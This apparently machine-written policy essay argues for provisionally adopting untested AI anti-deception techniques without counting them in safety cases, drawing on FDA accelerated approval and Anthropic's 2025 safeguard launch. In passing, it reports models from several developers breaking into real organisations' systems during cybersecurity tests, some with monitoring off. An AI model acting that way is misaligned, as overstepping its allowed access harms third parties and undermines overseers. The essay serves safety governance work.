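A minimum standard is an obvious answer to a weakest-link problem because it puts pressure on the developer that would otherwise do least. Varian reaches a similar conclusion about the law. Under the weakest-link rule, making a contributor pay for every failure doesn't generally produce the right effort. A court does better to set a level of reasonable care and make only those who fall below it pay, which also gives everyone the same level to aim for.

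*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, the nonprofit that Gleave helps run, proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards built entirely from defences that leading developers already use, so it doesn't require everyone to adopt something that nobody has tried. As the history of medicine shows, use alone doesn't prove that a defence works, but FAR.AI also tested four leading models itself and found that two held up far better than the others.

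A standard can require a particular method or a particular result. If it required the rival's training, all five developers would share whatever faults that training has. They would be less likely to share the same faults if the standard instead required them to keep deception below a certain level, because they could use different methods to meet it. FAR.AI's proposal is closer to requiring a result, because it specifies what a model should withstand.

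Standards for results depend on good measurements, which developers often lack. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across companies. It recommends that companies report results on shared benchmarks, including how often their safeguards block harmless requests.

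But a shared test can also become a common weakness. If the five developers use different methods but rely on the same flawed test, all five methods could pass even if none of them works. To reduce this risk, the standards body could have at least two groups design separate tests.

Sharing a testing company can also expose several developers to the same practical failures. In summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that the incidents involved the same outside testing company. The company may not have caused all of them, since each developer also had its own safeguards and role in the tests.

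Anthropic's case also shows how one developer's failure can help another find its own. *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests* (Moyo, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 past test runs after OpenAI disclosed its break-in. Anthropic found that three Claude models had entered the live systems of three organisations during exercises run with the testing company Irregular. The earliest incident dated from April, about three months before OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look.

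## Using a technique without relying on it

The earlier calculations support using a technique that takes few resources and is easy to remove while testing it, as long as nobody drops another safeguard or takes a new risk because of it. Provisional adoption is a way to meet that condition. The developer uses the technique but, until an independent test confirms that it works, makes safety decisions as if it were not in use.

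### The procedure

To adopt the rival's training provisionally, the company would:

1. keep every existing safeguard on;
2. leave the technique out of the release decision and the safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use;
3. run matched versions of the model with and without the technique;
4. fix in advance the test, the pass mark and the date for keeping or dropping the technique;
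5. keep the means to remove it;
6. publish the result, even if the technique fails.

Dropping an older safeguard would lower the risk only if the company were more than 83% confident in the new technique, and it is 40% confident. The company should also keep its safeguards on for models that only its own staff use. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported that OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models were also running without the monitoring used on public versions when they hacked three companies. Developers sometimes switch safeguards off to see what a model can do without them. A trial of anti-deception training doesn't require this, because both versions being compared can keep every other safeguard.

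A 40% chance of halving the risk does lower the expected risk from 10% to 8%, but a company that counts this reduction before the technique is independently tested is relying on a guess that is hard to check. Suppose the company will let its model advise hospital patients only if the yearly risk is below 9% (an invented limit). If it gave the technique credit in proportion to its confidence, it could approve hospital use whenever it thought the technique had more than a 20% chance of working. Managers who wanted the hospital contract would only have to defend a guess above 20%, and nobody would have good data to contradict them. If the company gives no credit, its estimate stays at 10% and it does not approve hospital use. If the technique then passes the independent 90/10 test, the estimate falls to 5.7% and hospital use can begin. The drawback is that patients may have to wait for a service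 that would have been safe enough.

The company can apply this rule by basing its safety case on tests of the version without the technique. It should also check that the version with the technique does no worse, in case the training does damage.

Serious harm is too rare to count, so the company can count conversations in which the model misleads its user. Suppose this happens in 2 of every 1,000 conversations and a working technique halves the rate. In 23,000 conversations with each version of the model, the company would expect about 46 misleading ones without the technique and 23 with it. If the technique must produce at least 13 fewer misleading conversations to pass, a working technique passes about 90% of the time and a useless one about 10%, as in the 90/10 test. The company would need more conversations if the people or programs judging them made many mistakes.

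A company that chooses the pass mark after seeing the counts can set it low enough for the technique to pass. If it lowered the mark from 13 to 5, about a third of useless techniques would pass, and a pass would justify 67% confidence instead of 86%. Extending a failed trial also raises the chance that a useless technique eventually passes, from 10% to about 15% if the company doubles the number of conversations and applies an equally strict pass mark again.

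The date prevents the company from leaving a failed or unfinished trial unresolved while staff get used to the technique and start to trust it. If the technique fails, the company should drop it, because at 7% confidence it would lower the yearly risk by an expected 0.3 points, less than its 1 point of drawbacks.

Publishing a failure saves other developers from adopting the same useless technique. The company should announce the trial before it starts, so outsiders notice if no result appears.

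### Which techniques a developer can remove

The table places several kinds of technique on a scale from easy to hard to remove. The times are rough estimates.

| Kind of technique | How the developer removes it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on requests and answers | Switches it off | Up to a day |
| Monitor that reads records afterwards | Switches it off | Up to a day |
| Limit on tools or internet access | Changes the permissions | Up to a day |
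| Adjustment to the model's internal activity while it runs | Stops making the adjustment | Up to a day |
| Adapter, a small trained add-on to an unchanged model | Detaches it | Up to a day |
| Extra training at the end of development | Returns to a saved copy | Days |
| Extra training early in development | Repeats the later stages without it | Weeks or months |
| Removal of dangerous material from the initial training data | Trains a new model from the start | Months |

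Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the easier safety techniques to adjust or withdraw. They are separate language models that read requests and answers and block information useful for making biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company can exempt vetted customers from some of the blocking and restore it if they misuse the exemption. It expects to strengthen the filters against newly discovered attacks within days to weeks. A developer can also easily test a filter like this by applying it to a random share of conversations with a model and comparing them with the rest.

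The rival's training is easiest to remove if the company applies it last, because the company can return to the copy it saved just before. If the company trains the model for customer service afterward, the saved copy lacks the customer service training. To keep that copy usable, the company has to apply every later update to both versions, which roughly doubles the work.

Filtering the initial training data, one of the methods in *Deep Ignorance*, is harder still. A developer could later train the model on the missing material, but the result would not be the same as a model trained on unfiltered data from the start. Training two leading models from scratch just to compare them would be extremely expensive, so developers will usually have to test filtering on small models and guess whether the result holds for large ones.

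Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot remove anything from their copies. Provisional adoption is therefore a poor fit for open-weight models, except during testing before release.

A technique can also be easy to remove even when the harm it prevents is permanent. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its computers, so that a thief would need a long time to copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). The company could lift that limit in minutes but could not recover stolen weights. It should test such a limit with staged attacks on dummy files while keeping the real files protected.

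### Accelerated approval of drugs

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let companies sell some drugs for serious diseases before trials show that patients live longer or feel better. It created this process, called accelerated approval, in response to AIDS. A company has to show that its drug improves a surrogate, a measurement such as tumour size that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. It can then sell the drug, but usually has to run confirmatory trials by agreed dates. The FDA converts the approval to an ordinary one if these trials show a benefit, and otherwise can ask or force the company to withdraw the drug.

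*Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* (Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues, 2022) reports the outcomes of 278 accelerated approvals. Some drugs appear more than once because the FDA approved them for several diseases.

| Years of approval | Approvals | Confirmed | Withdrawn | Pending at end of 2021 | Median years to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
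| 1992–2001 | 52 | 44 | 6 | 2 | 10.4 |
| 2002–2011 | 59 | 44 | 12 | 3 | 9.7 |
| 2012–2021 | 167 | 51 | 14 | 102 | 3.5 |

Companies confirmed 79% of the approvals from the first two decades, few of which are still open. Confirmation took a median of 3.2 years over the whole period, so many patients got useful drugs years earlier. But the FDA later withdrew some of the drugs, and those from the early decades had typically been in use for about ten years.

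Beakes-Read and colleagues, who worked for the drug company Amgen, judged the programme largely successful, but their figures show many delays. Of the 30 approvals pending for more than 3.2 years, only 10 were still on their original schedule. Another 12 were on time only because the FDA had agreed to new dates, 3 had missed their deadlines or not yet started a trial, and 5 remained on the market although their trials had not confirmed a benefit.

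Later research found similar problems with cancer drugs. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* reports that 18 of 67 American cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation had passed their deadline. It also examined 23 approvals that were based on trials without a comparison group and later withdrawn. Withdrawal took five years on average and ten at most.

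A delay in confirmation can be a bad sign. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that confirmatory trials showing a high clinical benefit took a median of 2.3 years, compared with 3.9 years for the others. An AI developer that looks only at the first few results may therefore be too optimistic about techniques still being tested.

Some confirmatory trials also added little evidence because they again measured a surrogate. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* reports that this was true of every required trial for 23 of 38 drugs approved between 2012 and 2017. Repeating the rival's own deception test would similarly add little confidence in the technique, even if it passed. Public registration helped outsiders spot missing results. They could find entries for 50 of the 52 required trials, and could see that companies had finished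 or stopped the trials for three drugs without reporting results.

Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, shows how long a failed drug can stay in use. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2011. A confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer contested the withdrawal and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

Congress changed the rules in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. Companies must report on the trial's progress about every six months, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs. The slowest trials and withdrawals in these studies mostly involve drugs approved before the reform, so they are a poor guide to how well the reform works.

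An AI developer could copy the reform by having its test ready before it adopts a technique. Under accelerated approval, a drug company can sell a drug before confirming its benefit, so it has little reason to hurry a trial that might take the drug off the market. Provisional adoption avoids this weakness because the developer can't use the technique to justify hospital use until the technique passes the test, which gives the developer a reason to finish it.

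The 79% confirmation rate is weak evidence of how many AI techniques would pass. Drugs in the programme had already met the FDA's usual standard of evidence for their effect on the surrogate, whereas only the rival has tested its training.

### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used on any earlier model, before determining whether the model needed them. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for dangerous models, these AI Safety Level 3 safeguards are for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy also requires them if Anthropic can't yet show that a model is well short of that capability. Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on some tests of this capability, and determining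 whether a model needs the safeguards takes longer as models get closer to the threshold.

Anthropic kept its older protections, including training models to refuse dangerous requests. It added the Constitutional Classifiers, checks on records of past use, and payments to outsiders who found ways around the classifiers. Outsiders had already attacked the classifiers on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explained that acting early let the company practise before the new protections were required, and that it might remove or adjust them if Opus 4 turned out not to need them.

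The case shows that a leading developer can add safeguards on incomplete evidence, keep the older ones and say publicly that it may remove the new ones. Anthropic also accepted filters that use computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions, though these drawbacks might have proved unnecessary.

But Anthropic doubted whether its model was dangerous enough to need the safeguards, while the company in the example doubts whether the technique works at all. Anthropic also relied fully on its new safeguards. It concluded that they made the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its weapons-related abilities, as the policy required, and released the model under that standard. If the filters had been useless, it would have released a possibly dangerous model because of false assurance. Relying on them may have been reasonable, since Anthropic had evidence that they helped, including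 many attempts by experts to get past them. But the case doesn't show that a company can use a safeguard without relying on it.

The announcement also didn't set a date for deciding whether Opus 4 needed the protections. A date might have mattered less here than in a drug trial, since leaving an unnecessary filter on mainly costs money and annoys some users.

### Can "no credit" survive commercial pressure?

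A manager whose competitor just launched a medical assistant will be tempted to count the rival's technique, even if the procedure forbids it. Companies can also rewrite their own rules. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accuses the company of changing an earlier commitment before the Opus 4 release. A commenter asked whether Anthropic had technically broken the commitment, since it had not determined that the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) rewrote the whole policy in February, saying it wanted to keep what had worked and improve the rest, and the policy had reached version 3.4 by July. Revising rules in light of experience is sensible, but a company could remove a no-credit rule in the same way if the rule exists only in its own policy.

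Basing the safety case on the version without the technique makes the rule harder to break unnoticed. To claim credit for the technique, a manager would have to replace one set of test results with another, which an outside auditor could see. Competitors could also adopt the rule together, so that none of them loses business by following it. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) describes this as a possible advantage of a common safety body, which could let companies coordinate without any of them slowing down alone.

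Auditors can't detect every change in how people work, however. A reviewer who believes that the model has become honest may read its answers less carefully, and no document will record the change. The earlier limit of a 28% chance that the company later drops an older safeguard did not include the technique's drawbacks. With those included, provisional adoption is better than refusal only if that chance is below 14%. A company that has often let temporary exceptions become permanent should refuse the technique until someone independently confirms that it works.

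### Paying for a safeguard that doesn't count yet

Firms may also decline to pay for a technique that they can't use to justify anything. It is expected to protect users during the trial, but users don't pay firms for protection they can't see.

The company may be able to count the technique later, since the technique has a 42% chance of passing the 90/10 test. If a pass would open up a hospital contract worth $10 million in profit (another invented figure), the trial is worth up to $4.2 million to the company, minus whatever it loses by starting the contract later. Because of that loss, the company will want a fast test.

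This reply fails when the company gains nothing from showing that the technique works. A developer that already sells its chatbot for every purpose it cares about gets no new business from proving that the chatbot has become more honest. It also gains no business if the technique mainly protects people who aren't the developer's customers, such as the victims of an attack planned with the model's help. In those cases, a law, a large customer or an industry standard would have to give the developer a reason to adopt and test the technique.

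### Users who get the version without the technique

A matched comparison deliberately withholds a possible protection from some people. They keep all the safeguards they had before the trial, but the company expects the technique to do more good than harm, so it can't claim to be neutral between the versions.

The comparison group can be small. A chatbot that handles a million conversations a day gets through 23,000 in about half an hour, so the company could give the technique to all but a tiny share of its users. It can also stop early if one version does much worse. And the comparison group may do better, as in the trial of heart drugs, where patients taking the placebo were less likely to die.

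Some dangers are too serious to leave even a tiny comparison group without the technique. If a technique stops a model from helping with weapons, an attacker could open new accounts until one reached the unprotected version. The developer should instead apply the technique for all users and compare the two versions privately by hiring experts to attack both.

Consent is harder to handle. Patients in a drug trial agree to take part, while most chatbot users don't know which version they have. The company could ask for volunteers, but they may use the chatbot differently from other users. It could instead tell all users that it runs such trials and let them opt out, though this is weaker than the consent doctors require.

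### What developers could do together

If five developers each ran a full trial of the same five techniques, they would need 25 trials. If they instead assigned each technique to two developers and shared the results, they would need ten. The two developers should each write their own tests. Two trials per technique would give some idea of whether the effect carries over from one company's models to another's, and the remaining developers could run a quick check on their own models before relying on the result.

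The five developers could also stagger adoption. In medicine, researchers sometimes introduce a treatment at one hospital after another in random order, so that the hospitals still waiting serve as a comparison group. If the developers started a month apart and each ran a three-month trial, the first result would arrive before the last two had started. This would make a fault less likely to affect all five at once, which is the main danger in the earlier calculation. Random order would also mean that the same careful company didn't always have to go first.

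Each developer should still run its own matched versions, because developers' models and customers differ. Developers also have to share results as they come in. Otherwise, staggered adoption could start a cascade in which later developers adopt the technique only because earlier ones did.

For weakest-link dangers, all five should instead adopt a promising technique at once, as long as each keeps its older safeguards and tests the technique in private.

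Companies will find failures the hardest results to share, especially failures of their own techniques, because reporting those may drive away customers and invite lawsuits. They lose little by reporting that a rival's technique didn't work. An outside group could hold the list of trials and release each result on a date agreed beforehand.

### The planned standards body

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI could run such a scheme, but the plans so far are mainly about testing models. They grew out of a proposal by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that he wanted a US-led body to vet leading models before release and slow the industry down if necessary. FINRA is the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

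The body had not launched by late September. The three companies had first wanted federal oversight, but Stan reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. They then went ahead without the government. 李 says a working group was still discussing who should lead the body and who could join. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, though the group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Meta and many developers of open models would probably not take part in the first round of evaluations.

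According to 李, the body would set testing standards, certify auditors, set rules for reporting safety incidents and specify how developers should carry out their voluntary commitments. These tasks don't include testing individual safety techniques. A test of a finished model can show that it rarely deceives people, but not whether the rival's training, an older safeguard or something else is responsible. A developer that removes the older safeguard after a good result might therefore remove what was limiting the deception.

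The body could fill this gap without changing much. When it arranges a model test, it could ask for a second version without the new technique and have the same testers examine both. Its rules on incidents could cover techniques that failed a trial, and its rules on voluntary commitments could require developers to say which safeguards they are relying on when they decide whether to release a model.

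It would also need a way to make companies act on the results. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology said that outside testers can find problems but can't, on their own, change what companies do. She called for measurement standards, ways to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix the problems testers find. For a technique on trial, that duty would mean removing it after a failed test, or at least continuing to give it no credit.
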